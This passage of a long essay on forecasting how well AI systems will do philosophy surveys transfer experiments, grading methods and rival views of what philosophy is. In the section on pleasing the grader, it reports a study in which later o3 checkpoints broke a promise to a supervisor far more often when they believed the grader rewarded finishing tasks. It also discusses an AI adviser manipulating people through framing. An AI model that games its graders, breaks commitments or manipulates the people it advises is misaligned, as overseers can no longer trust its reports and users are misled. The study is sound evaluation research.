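For proofs, Lean takes the place of the tests. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that this is much stricter than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. Tests for programs are less reliable, because a buggy program can pass a limited set of them (*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, 2026). For example, if the developer had forgotten to test 1900, a program that called every fourth year a leap year would have received full reward.

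The method fails at step 2 for the essay on free will. A computer can count the words and confirm that the cited books exist, but it can't tell whether the essay has shown that free will is compatible with determinism. Rewarding the conclusion wouldn't help either, because a bad argument can end in compatibilism as easily as a good one. Rewarding only the final answer often works in mathematics because bad reasoning seldom produces the right number.

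Some parts of philosophy are more promising. Weinberg lists questions that can be solved at least in principle, such as whether an argument is valid or what a belief implies. But as with Pensatura, a computer can usually check the answers only after someone has put the argument into formal terms.

### How far mathematics has come

Results from autumn 2026 show what AI can now do in mathematics, where proofs can be checked reliably. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on October 6, and the average result took about three hours of computing, according to Weinberg. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician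 just solved math’s most famous problem*). *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In papers dated December 4, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by showing that a space can have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. OpenAI gave two proofs, one of which already has a Lean version (Morrison, 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*).

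The explanations are much worse than the proofs. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, but it ran to over 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Weinberg quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found OpenAI's October papers so badly written that nobody could read them without AI help.

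Lean accepts unreadable proofs as well as clear ones, and clarity seems to have lagged behind correctness even within mathematics. This is a small piece of evidence against strong transfer to philosophy, since clear explanation and a sense of which steps matter are a large part of it. But some proofs may have no short, clear version, and nobody has shown that the developers tried hard to train for clarity.

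### From o1 to later models

OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, showed a similar contrast in September 2024. In OpenAI's comparison, it did far better than the earlier GPT-4o in subjects such as calculus and chemistry, only slightly better in English exams, and a little worse in personal writing. Some people concluded that philosophy would be among the last subjects to benefit.

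Results from later models only partly support this. Extended "thinking" made little difference to how well models rated philosophical arguments, but the two best raters were both reasoning models. In the three-year study with philosophers, GPT-4.5's answers scored well above GPT-4's. GPT-4.5 does not reason at length before it answers, so short philosophical answers can evidently improve a good deal without o1-style reasoning.

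We can't measure how much training on checkable problems transfers to philosophy by comparing released models, because companies change the pretraining text, model size and several kinds of posttraining at once. We need experiments that change one thing at a time.

### Four transfer experiments

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) trained a 14-billion-weight model on mathematics alone. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu et al., 2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model on 5,000 mathematics problems and compared it with copies trained in other ways. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-weight model on checkable questions from fields such as physics, mathematics and economics, and reported its scores by subject,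 including philosophy.

| Experiment | Change in mathematics (points) | Change elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, models trained on mathematics or code | +11.1 | −0.3 on law, medicine, finance and fact-checking |
| Huan and colleagues | +26.1 | +7.5 on conversation, common sense, following instructions and spotting false statements |
| Yin and colleagues | +8.2 | +37.7 on open-ended requests |
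| *GRPO-VPS*, standard method | +5.4 | −0.8 on philosophy, −1.8 on history, −2.7 on law |

Much of the apparent contradiction between these results may come from where the models started. Huan and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both started from models that had only been pretrained, and such models often don't answer questions in a usable form. On a test of answering questions about a passage in conversation, Huan and colleagues' model scored 10% before this training and 28% after. That one test accounts for more than half of the average gain outside reasoning tasks. The model could probably read the passages before this training, and may mainly have learned to answer in a usable form.

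In a second, controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues started from a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one. They trained three copies, each on 40,000 problems from one area. The copies trained on mathematics and on code both got significantly worse overall on tasks outside their own area. The starting model had already made the easy gains, as have the leading models whose future we want to forecast.

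*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training in other fields clearly improved models' performance in mathematics, code and science, but that the gains were much smaller on harder mathematics and code tests than on easier ones. Such transfer may therefore be better at bringing out ability that a model already has from pretraining than at producing expertise. Since pretraining text contains plenty of philosophy, we might expect transfer to help a weak model write a competent student essay, but not to help a strong one write an original article.

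The choice of tests also matters, because the questions in law, medicine and finance have answer keys, and many depend on facts that training in mathematics doesn't teach. The same is true of the multiple-choice philosophy questions in *GRPO-VPS*. There are only about 500 of them, so the drop from 40.4% to 39.6% is about four questions and could easily be chance. The paper's own method, which also rewards steps that make the correct answer more probable, reached 42.7%, but that gain could also be chance. These are the most direct figures we have for philosophy, and they mostly measure what a small model knows about the subject.

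Multiple-choice scores can also rise without the model getting better at the subject. In *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025), training on only 100 history questions raised a model's history score by 14.8 points, apparently because the model learned to give very short answers.

### Open-ended requests

Yin and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant of the four because it involves open-ended requests, which have no answer key. They kept the algorithm and the number of training prompts the same, but varied where the prompts came from and what earned a reward. The main alternative to an automatic check was a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people would prefer.

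| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Open-ended (Arena-Hard) | Open-ended (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 26.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 64.2 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 65.8 | 34.3 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 79.4 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics with automatically checked answers produced 71% of the best improvement on one open-ended test and 45% on the other. This transfer was substantial, but it then levelled off. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields, scored only 65.0 on Arena-Hard. Transfer in the other direction was stronger, since the model trained on chat requests did almost as well in mathematics as the one trained on mathematics.

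Other language models graded the open-ended answers, and they may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. When the researchers used a different judge, the gap on Arena-Hard between chat training and mathematics training shrank from 15 points to 8. Most of the requests were also ordinary, and a model can get much better at answering them without getting any better at spotting a bad argument.

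The training method also matters. When Huan and colleagues trained a model to imitate a stronger model's mathematics solutions instead of rewarding correct answers, its average score on non-reasoning tasks fell from 45.7 to 29.0, or to 21.1 if the solutions included long reasoning. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics harmed other abilities less than imitation did, though it brought them only limited gains. A company that makes a cheap reasoning model by imitation could therefore raise its mathematics score while making its philosophy worse.

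Even among problems with checkable answers, it is hard to predict whether training on one kind will help with another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics made models better at puzzles but often worse at programming, while in *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved algebra. We should therefore be cautious about predicting that training on mathematics will make models better at metaphysics.

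### Tasks that involve arguments

Two other studies come closer to philosophy because they test argument. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2026) tested models from 2025 on tasks from scientific debate. OpenAI's o3 identified testable claims with 96% accuracy, but it was only 49.5% accurate at classifying sentences in authors' replies to reviewers as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. A 3-billion-parameter model did better than o3 after training on such tasks, so o3 may have struggled partly because it was unfamiliar with how the dataset's makers applied the labels.

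The researchers also conclude that models can reorganise arguments but not construct new ones. This conclusion is too strong, because they scored the models' replies to reviewers by similarity to human authors' replies, and a good reply can make a different point in different words.

*ArgGYM*, the benchmark of generated puzzles about arguments that defeat one another, makes part of argumentation automatically checkable. Training a small model with that check as the reward raised its success on new puzzles from 20.4% to 53.3%, and the gains carried over to some of thirteen outside tests but not others. Extended reasoning raised the score of one version of Google's Gemma 4 on the puzzles from 14.4% to 27.3%, though it did little for the rating of philosophical arguments. It may help more with the puzzles because they state which considerations outrank which, and reasoning models seem to be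 good at applying stated rules.

### Substitutes for a check

If transfer is weak, developers can still train on philosophy directly, provided they find another way to judge the answers. Having experts mark every answer would take far too long. Each of Yin and colleagues' main training runs produced about 61,000 answers in about three hours on a single machine. At ten minutes per answer, roughly what experts needed for one short critique in the dataset of philosophical arguments, marking the answers from just one of these small runs would take one philosopher about five years of full-time work.

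Developers therefore collect human preferences for a limited number of answers and train a reward model to predict the rest. The reward model learns whatever influenced the raters, including length, confidence and agreement with their own opinions. If the raters don't notice when arguments are circular, their preferences won't teach the reward model to penalise circularity.

A rubric replaces the overall preference with a list of requirements. For the essay on free will, it might require a definition of free will, a fair statement of the case against compatibilism and a reply to the strongest objection. A model then checks the essay against the list. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses this approach for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Rubrics can catch omissions, such as the arguments that are promised but never given in AI-written papers. But an essay can meet a requirement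 to answer an objection even if its answer is bad, and nobody can list in advance the original idea that would make an essay worth publishing.

Another option is to let a model judge the whole text. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge to distinguish good existing examples from the texts of a model in training, and rewards that model when the judge classifies its text as a real example. On some tasks with checkable answers, this worked at least as well as rewarding correct answers directly. The method also produced grant applications that fooled human experts more often than those of strong rival models.

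Training a judge on examples might work less well in philosophy. In arithmetic the examples are all correct, so the judge can learn to recognise errors. Published papers on free will contradict one another, so the easiest thing for the judge to learn from them is how a philosophy paper usually reads. A judge that looks for sound arguments may be too lenient, as Claude Opus 4.5 was with objections to definitions, and a model training against such a judge would earn rewards for many bad objections.

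In debate, a method researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, two models argue opposite sides before a judge. The hope is that the judge will recognise a flaw they would otherwise have missed when the opponent points it out. The dataset of philosophical arguments provides some support for this, since most of the raters' large disagreements shrank after discussion. But the more persuasive debater may win with the worse argument, and a debate about free will can end in conflicting intuitions that neither side can defend any further.

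With all of these substitutes, the model's progress depends on how good the grading is, unless one of the proposals for training AI to do better philosophy than its graders works.

### Learning to please the grader

Training may also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in saved copies of o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. They trained each copy further on invented documents. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other version reversed these preferences. They then gave the model a programming task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

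The copy from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%, so what the model had learned about the grader affected its behaviour much more late in training. On average, its coding style also followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely as training went on.

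When answers can be checked automatically and reliably, a model can usually score well only by being right. On a conceptual question, it may score just as well by guessing the grader's opinions, for example by defending compatibilism to a compatibilist. So even if good habits transfer from mathematics to philosophy, the habit of pleasing the grader may transfer too. That would make philosophy scores harder to interpret, because a model could score higher by getting better at predicting its graders' opinions. Researchers could test for this by telling a model that its essay will go to a compatibilist, then to an opponent of compatibilism, and checking whether the quality of its arguments for each side changes.

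### What transfer means for forecasts

We can summarise the options in a rough equation:

improvement in philosophy = transfer rate × improvement from checkable training + improvement from other training

Suppose a forecaster expects the next two years of training on problems with checkable answers to halve models' errors in mathematics. GPT-5's error on the rated philosophical arguments was 0.080. If all of the improvement transferred to philosophy, that error would fall to 0.040. If only a tenth of it transferred, the error would fall to 0.076, a change too small for the current dataset to detect reliably.

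If training on problems with checkable answers also makes AI systems much better at philosophy, their philosophy should improve along with their general capabilities, and the mathematics results of 2026 are a good reason to expect better philosophy soon. If it helps philosophy only a little, people who judge AI by its philosophy will underestimate its progress in mathematics and programming, and those who extrapolate from the mathematics results will expect too much of its philosophy.

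The experiments support an answer in between, with sizeable transfer for weak models and little sign of it at expert level. They used models far smaller than the leading ones, and larger models might transfer more, although the one comparison of sizes suggests otherwise. Hu and colleagues found that as models got larger, gains in the area of training grew more than gains outside it.

Even if training on problems with checkable answers does little for philosophy, models could still improve at it through training on open-ended tasks. Yin and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture of mathematics and chat requests kept its gains in mathematics and made most of the open-ended gains as well. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), training on writing and other open-ended tasks left one model's mathematics and science scores about where they were,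 and raised another's score on difficult science questions from 51.6% to 58.7%. Companies can apparently train models for open-ended work without losing much ability in other areas. Progress in philosophy would then depend on whether anyone builds good enough graders for it, which is hard to predict from mathematics scores.

To test how strongly this training transfers to philosophy, researchers could take a large model that already answers questions properly, train it only on checkable problems, and save copies along the way. Each copy would judge a set of new philosophical arguments and write objections to them, and experts would mark the results without knowing which copy had produced them. Transfer would be strong if the marks rose along with the mathematics scores, and weak if they stayed flat while those scores improved. OpenAI already has such copies from the o3 run that Højmark and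 colleagues studied, so it could start with those.

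## Is philosophy a different kind of task from science and mathematics?

The transfer experiments used small models and asked few philosophical questions, so forecasts of how well AI will do philosophy still depend heavily on the forecaster's view of what philosophy is. An AI system that masters science and mathematics should master philosophy soon afterwards if philosophers use much the same methods, but philosophy could lag for years if philosophers do something that nobody understands well.

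Someone can be optimistic about future AI philosophy without treating today's AI philosophy as a guide to it. Some optimists expect the improvement to come from methods that nobody has tried yet, so a current model's essay on free will is nearly irrelevant to their predictions.

### Why philosophy might fall behind

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also works on AI safety, has worried for years that AI's philosophical competence could lag dangerously behind its abilities in coding, mathematics and science. In 2026 Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed Dai about whether this lag is inevitable.

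In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2019) describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions when they have no established method for answering them. It may work on any problem, but it is very slow, so people have done best by using it to find faster methods. For example, they used philosophy to work out how to do science, rather than to answer questions about nature one at a time. Nobody has found a comparable method for the questions that remain.

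In mathematics, a proof can end a dispute, perhaps after another round or two of finding and fixing mistakes, but in philosophy there may be no number of objections and replies after which we can safely stop. Dai compares philosophy to an imaginary computer that can revise its answers. Suppose it prints "yes" on Monday, "no" on Tuesday, and "yes" from Wednesday on. If "yes" is correct, the computer has solved the problem, but on Thursday nobody can tell that it has finished revising.

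Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities:

1. proposing new ideas, arguments and objections;
2. evaluating them;
3. changing how one does both, in response to the arguments one has met.

A developer could train a model to evaluate arguments and then search for the ones it rates highest. Dai doubts that this would be safe in the long run, because it leaves out the other two activities, which seem very hard for machine learning to capture. Good examples of new ideas are scarce, and the changes in a philosopher's thinking mostly go unrecorded. Reading Hume at twenty may lead someone to distrust a certain kind of argument for forty years, but the training text includes only their published papers.

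Since 2019, models have been better at proposing ideas than this suggests, and worse at evaluating them. Claude Opus 4.5 easily produced objections to definitions, but it accepted nearly twice as many of the objections as human raters did. Proposing a thesis worth a whole article is harder, and Goldstein did that himself.

Little is known yet about how well models do the third activity. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it can carry a lesson from one inquiry to the next only through saved notes or later training. Tests that ask for one essay or one rating don't measure how well it does this. If Dai is right that the third activity matters, a model could match a good philosopher in every exchange and still reach worse conclusions after a thousand of them. Current performance would then be a fair guide to how good the next model's essays will be, but a poor one to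 the conclusions AI systems would reach after a long inquiry.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compared philosophy to drawing hands, a well-known weakness of image generators at the time. They drew most things well but often gave people four or six fingers, or two thumbs. Suggested causes included the many poses a hand can take and how small and blurry hands are in most photographs. Dai thinks philosophy has similar problems, since good examples are scarce and much of the text that people label "philosophy" is unhelpful.

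In some ways, a model's images of hands are easier to improve than its philosophy. Anyone can take more photographs of hands, whereas good philosophy takes a long time to write. Anatomists understand how hands work, but nobody has a good theory of how philosophers do philosophy. Even a child can spot a sixth finger, but it is hard to see whether a model has improved at philosophy.

Image models have since become much better at hands, so people who took the extra fingers as a permanent limit were wrong. The improvement fits Dai's argument, since Dai expected hands to be fairly easy in the longer run because of those advantages.

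How strongly the example of AI-generated hands supports the argument depends on why the hands improved. If they improved because developers collected pictures of hands and trained models on them, the example is weaker support, since developers can't easily do the same for philosophy. If they improved mainly because the models became better at everything, philosophy may improve for the same reason. The ratings of philosophical arguments offer some support for the second explanation, because the error on those ratings roughly halved between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 although companies had little commercial reason to work on philosophy. The ratings also suggest that Dai is too pessimistic about recognising improvement, since the experts mostly agreed after discussion, though the critiques they judged were not beyond their own level.

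Dai raises another problem in a comment on the post. Almost nobody trusted AI systems to do philosophy at the time, but many more people would if the systems seemed to improve, and it would be hard to change their minds if the improvement wasn't real.

### If philosophy is one more science

Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is much less unusual than philosophers believe. A forum post, *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), summarises his view that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural science. He thinks it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and that theoretical physics might be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. He also thinks philosophy advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre, rather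 than through a series of visionary leaps.

The post concludes that if we can build AI systems that automate the natural and formal sciences, we can also build ones that automate philosophy. If progress comes in small steps, thousands of copies of a model could work on different small problems at once.

This would make the weak philosophy papers that AI systems write today a poor guide to what future systems will write. AI results in mathematics would be a better guide, because philosophy would follow the same path a few years later.

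But that conclusion doesn't follow without further argument. AI progress has been very uneven across the sciences, and even across tasks within AI research. Even if philosophy differs from mathematics no more than nursing research does, AI progress in philosophy could still lag far behind progress in mathematics. Similar methods also don't guarantee similar feedback. A physicist and a philosopher may both propose a theory, try it on hard cases and prefer the simpler of two rivals, but the physicist can sometimes build a detector to find out who was right. A commenter on the post says that contradictions are less apparent in philosophy than in mathematics and that "reality doesn't push back". The post's writer also thinks, though without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson.

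Another commenter asks why, if philosophy is just another science, we have formal accounts of mathematics and science but nothing like one for philosophy. Mathematics has formal logic, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives a program *L* bits long an initial weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

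Philosophy lacks the kind of formal theory that science and mathematics have, but this may not matter much for forecasting AI. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and scientists made discoveries for centuries without it. Developers didn't need it to build models that are useful in science, so they may not need a formal theory of philosophy either. Formal logic has directly helped mathematics, though, because Lean couldn't check proofs without it.

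Ludwig Wittgenstein thought philosophy's job was to clear up confusions that arise from language, not to build theories. If he was right, language models may already be close to the best humans at philosophy. People use them every day to clarify and criticise writing, and companies have strong commercial reasons to keep making them better at it. Current performance would then be an excellent guide to future performance, because there would be little room for improvement.

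That overestimates current models. When Claude Opus 4 misjudged the argument about Aunt Dahlia, it confused a report of a moral belief with a moral claim, which is the kind of confusion Wittgenstein wanted philosophers to clear up. The unreadable version of the Riemann proof also suggests that clarity doesn't come automatically with intelligence. Success at this kind of philosophy is also hard to measure, since a person may stop feeling puzzled because a model has flattered them rather than removed the confusion. Williamson would reject this whole view of philosophy, since he thinks that people who study knowledge are no more concerned with the word "knowledge" than ornithologists are with the word "bird".

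### Philosophical skill as a by-product

Bentham's Bulldog argues that philosophical ability might come with general intelligence. Humans can think about Newcomb's problem, apparently as a by-product of a more general ability to reason, even though solving it never helped our ancestors reproduce. Unlike evolution, AI developers want their systems to think clearly about important subjects, so we might expect those systems to become better philosophers than we are.

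On this view, current performance is a good guide to what future systems will be able to do. Bentham's Bulldog estimates, though only from impression, that models already do philosophy better than most undergraduates. Nobody set out to build models that were good at philosophy, and if this ability came as a by-product, further improvement might follow.

Evolution produced philosophers without selecting for philosophical ability, but this is only one example, so it tells us little about how often such processes produce philosophers. People had brains like ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote a philosophical treatise, so philosophy also required writing, teaching and a long history of argument. Language models learn the results of that history from their training text, which gives them a head start. But their present skill may come mostly from that text, in which case it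 won't necessarily keep growing as they become more intelligent.

Bentham's Bulldog sees other weaknesses. Careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs consistent, so a system that started from the wrong intuitions would still be wrong. And a system that can't feel pain might not see why pain is bad. The reply is that models pick up human judgements from human text, and current models do agree that intense, pointless pain is bad. This explains how a model could match our moral judgement, but it gives no reason to think the model would notice a mistake nearly all of us make.

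Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, also expects AI systems to gain this ability by default eventually. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith 2026) focuses on how we extend our concepts to unfamiliar cases, such as whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments. Philosophy is "human-like", in his sense, if it extends concepts in ways that people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith thinks a superintelligent system would know which ways those are, but he worries more about whether it would be disposed to use them.

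Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Suppose an AI adviser can predict that you will accept a proposal described one way and reject the same proposal described another way. The adviser can't simply ask you which description respects your freedom to decide, because it would have to describe the problem first, and your answer might depend on how it did so.

A model can be able to do good philosophy without being disposed to do it, so its current performance may understate its ability. It may write a shallow essay because it can't do better, or because nothing in its training or the prompt led it to try. Worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly about the rated arguments, so at least some of their shallowness wasn't due to a lack of ability. A test could also overstate how well a future system will reason in practice, since the system might argue brilliantly in the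 test and then reason quite differently when it advises someone.

However, Carlsmith's argument about ability is close to true by definition, since a system that is better than humans at everything is better than humans at philosophy. We can't infer from this the order in which abilities will arrive, and Carlsmith accepts that getting philosophical ability earlier might matter a lot. In a comment on the essay, Dai asks what would happen if AI systems surpassed humans in most areas while their philosophy was still lagging or distorted. Carlsmith's argument is compatible with that outcome, so it is little help in forecasting the next five years.

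### Can graders recognise philosophy better than their own?

Even if philosophical ability doesn't arrive as a by-product, developers could try to train for it. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a ladder on which each generation of AI systems grades the next:

1. Human philosophers grade a model's reasoning, for skill and not for agreement with their own views.
2. Developers train the model on those grades until it is somewhat better than most human philosophers.
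3. That model grades the next one, which becomes better still.
4. Each new model then grades its successor.

The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Most philosophers could not have written Derek Parfit's books, but they can tell that the books are very good. One reader of the essay at Forethought did not find this assumption at all obvious, and there are reasons to doubt it. We judge Parfit with the help of decades of published criticism, which a grader facing a new argument doesn't have. To know whether an argument survives the best objection, a grader also has to think of that objection or rely on someone else to do so. By contrast, a computer can check a formal proof line by line without coming up with any new ideas.

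Suppose graders can reliably assess work one step above their own level. Ten generations could then improve by ten steps. But if the margin halves with each generation, the total improvement is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never reaches two steps. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be surprising if the ability to recognise better philosophy abruptly stopped at some level, but a margin that shrinks this way would also stall progress.

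Small errors could also accumulate. Suppose each generation of models has a standard for good philosophy that correlates at 0.95 with the previous generation's, and the errors are independent. After ten generations, the correlation with the original human standard would be 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60. We would have trouble telling whether the later models were reasoning better than we do or had learned to favor something else.

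Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several lines of models and trusting them where they agree. This would catch some random errors but miss those that all the models learned from the same books. The models also get most of their philosophical skill from the text they share.

Carlsmith explains why philosophy is harder to grade than other work that can't be checked quickly. We can't yet check a model's forecasts about 2040, but we can at least test it on forecasts about next month. In ethics, no later event reveals the answer, and even if people come to agree, they may all be wrong.

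The evidence on current graders gives little support to the second rung. Models that grade university essays often misjudge the best ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 was a lenient judge of objections. GPT-5 came fairly close to an expert on the rated arguments, but most of those were at a level human experts could handle. Researchers could test the assumption directly by having undergraduates rank papers by doctoral students and professors, then comparing their rankings with an expert panel's. If the undergraduates did well, the ladder would have some support, at least on its lowest rungs.

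If the ladder could work, how well current models judge philosophy would matter more than how well they write it. A model with excellent judgement could train a better successor even if its own writing were mediocre, whereas writing well would not stop a model with poor judgement from passing on its mistakes.

### Choosing methods on questions with known answers

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman proposed a method that doesn't require anyone to grade philosophy. Researchers would study which rules of reasoning lead AI systems to correct answers where the answers are knowable. One rule might be to ask whether you would accept the same argument if it favoured your political opponents. Researchers would choose a small, simple set of rules that worked well, so that nobody could hide their preferred conclusions in the rules. They would then train an AI system to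 deceive people while obeying the rules, to test whether the rules could stop it, and apply the rules that survived to harder questions, including philosophical ones.

Shulman's evidence is that better rules have already improved science. Only about half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate, he says, partly because researchers choose how to present their data after seeing it. Some journals now accept or reject a study based on its plan, before anyone has the results, and those studies seem to replicate about as well as they should.

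Better reasoning about facts would also help with some moral questions. Shulman mentions people who argued against letting women into a profession because, they said, women didn't want to enter it. If that were true, the ban would have been pointless. Many moral positions have rested on factual claims or arguments this bad, and a system that reasons well about facts could expose them without a special talent for ethics.

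The proposal is less convincing for disagreements that would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. In Bentham's Bulldog's version, developers train several superintelligent systems that weight intuition, simplicity and other considerations differently, then trust the one that does best on checkable questions. A system that gives intuition very little weight might well do best, because many results in modern physics seem absurd. But in ethics, the intuition that it is wrong to torture someone for fun is among the best evidence we have, and that system would have learned to ignore such evidence.

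Two systems might also tie on every checkable question and still disagree about ethics, so the contest would give us no way to choose between them. Dai expressed a similar doubt in 2023, arguing that it would be suspicious if the same AI-based methods worked equally well for science and philosophy, since we understand the methods of science much better and they don't look very similar to those of philosophy.

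In reply to a reader, Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the systems should also have to correctly answer philosophical questions where we are confident of the answer. This would rule out the system that ignores the conviction about torture. But as the reader pointed out, we would need a method for deciding which philosophical answers count as right, and the contest was supposed to choose that method.

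Shulman describes a further practical difficulty. A good test of reasoning would be whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1900 could predict quantum mechanics. But history contains few surprises this big, and they aren't independent, so training a system on the answer about quantum mechanics gives it a hint about nuclear weapons. Developers could produce millions of practice questions about individual people's lives, but not about scientific revolutions.

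If Shulman's proposal works, the philosophical essays that AI systems write today are a poor guide to how well future systems will do philosophy. We would learn more from forecasting contests and other checkable tests, and from whether rules that help on one kind of question also help on very different kinds.

### Using more computing

Strohmaier is optimistic without assuming any new training method. He thinks some sceptics have an outdated view of AI systems, in which their abilities come only from pretraining text. He also argues that philosophy is well suited to AI because the areas of philosophy depend on one another. The answer to a question in metaphysics may depend on the meaning of a word, on what we can know, and on a result in physics. Few humans can follow all of these debates. Strohmaier suggests that AI agents could find the relevant claims, formalise large numbers of published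 theories, and use software tools to search for counterexamples.

It doesn't matter for this work that AI prose is often bad. The work doesn't take great originality either, and Strohmaier points out that AI has already shown enough originality to find a new algorithm for multiplying matrices. But he acknowledges that there is no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem.

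The dependence between areas could also compound a system's errors. Suppose an argument in metaphysics relies on five claims from other fields, and the system is right about each of them 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. A specialist in each field could catch some of the errors, but paying them would mean the work was no longer cheap.

Larger scale helps most when failures are easy to discard. If a program can check whether a counterexample refutes a formal theory, a thousand attempts are well worth making even if only one succeeds. Without such a check, the successes are hard to find. At the rates in Drucker and Mahowald's sample, human raters would accept about 320 out of 1,000 objections to ordinary definitions, while Claude Opus 4.5 would accept about 600. Even if those 600 included all 320, nearly half would be ones the human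 raters would reject.

Strohmaier expects AI to help even on questions that have no definite answer, by working out which combinations of views a person could reasonably hold together. This seems plausible and would be useful, because we would understand the options better, but we would still have to choose between them.

On this view, a paper a chatbot writes from one prompt is a poor guide to what even current models could do. A better guide would be a large project with today's models, such as an attempt to formalise everything philosophers have published on one narrow question. The results would show whether more computing improves the quality of the philosophy or only increases the quantity.

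### Where formal checks exist

Strohmaier considers decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics, which starts from explicit assumptions about what exists, among the most promising areas for AI. But philosophy does not divide neatly into checkable fields and others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Philosophy* describes uses of computers in most major areas, including ethics and the philosophy of mind, and even the most formal fields contain questions that no computer can settle.

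The Sleeping Beauty problem shows where philosophy differs from science and mathematics. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, giving her a drug between the two wakings that makes her forget the first. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

In 1,000 runs of the experiment, we would expect about 500 awakenings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so a third of all awakenings follow heads. A program could quickly confirm this, and nobody disputes it. Some philosophers conclude that Sleeping Beauty's confidence in heads should be one third. Others say one half, because the coin is fair and she knew in advance that she would wake up. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that one third is right, but more runs of the program won't persuade anyone who says one half.

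Most areas have a part that a person or program can check and a part that stays open:

| Area | Checkable part | Open part |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | What a theory recommends in a given case | Which theory we should follow |
| Formal epistemology | What follows from a rule for changing one's beliefs | Whether the rule is rational |
| Axiomatic metaphysics | Whether a proof from the axioms is valid | Whether the axioms are true |
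| Ethics | The factual premises, and whether the verdicts are consistent | How much weight conflicting intuitions deserve |
| History of philosophy | Whether a quotation is accurate | What the philosopher meant |

Much more of the work in decision theory can be checked than in ethics or the study of Hegel, and AI systems should get better at this checkable work as they get better at mathematics. Current models' weak performance on it is a poor guide to the future, because developers already know how to train for such work. A forecaster can reasonably expect AI systems to prove important theorems in formal epistemology soon, regardless of how good their philosophical essays are now.

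Mathematical ability is a much weaker guide to the open part of philosophy, where a model's present philosophical judgement is some of the best evidence we have. But that evidence has to come from the right area. If a system proves a striking theorem about rational choice next year, we should expect more theorems, but we will have learned little about whether it can tell when a moral theory has gone wrong.

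## How far can a trend in capability be projected?

We can forecast how well AI systems will handle the open part of philosophy in a few years from how well they handle it now and how fast they are improving. In the three-year study with philosophers, OpenAI's models averaged 2.85 out of 5 in 2023, 3.75 in 2024 and 4.35 in 2025. If the score kept rising by 0.60 points a year, as it did from 2024 to 2025, it would reach 4.95 in 2026 and 5.55 in 2027, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 5.

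The three scores also don't show what caused the improvement. If the answers got better because the models were larger, a still larger model might improve them again. But the improvement may instead have come from OpenAI teaching its models to organise a short essay, a gain it can't repeat with the next model.

### What a projection assumes

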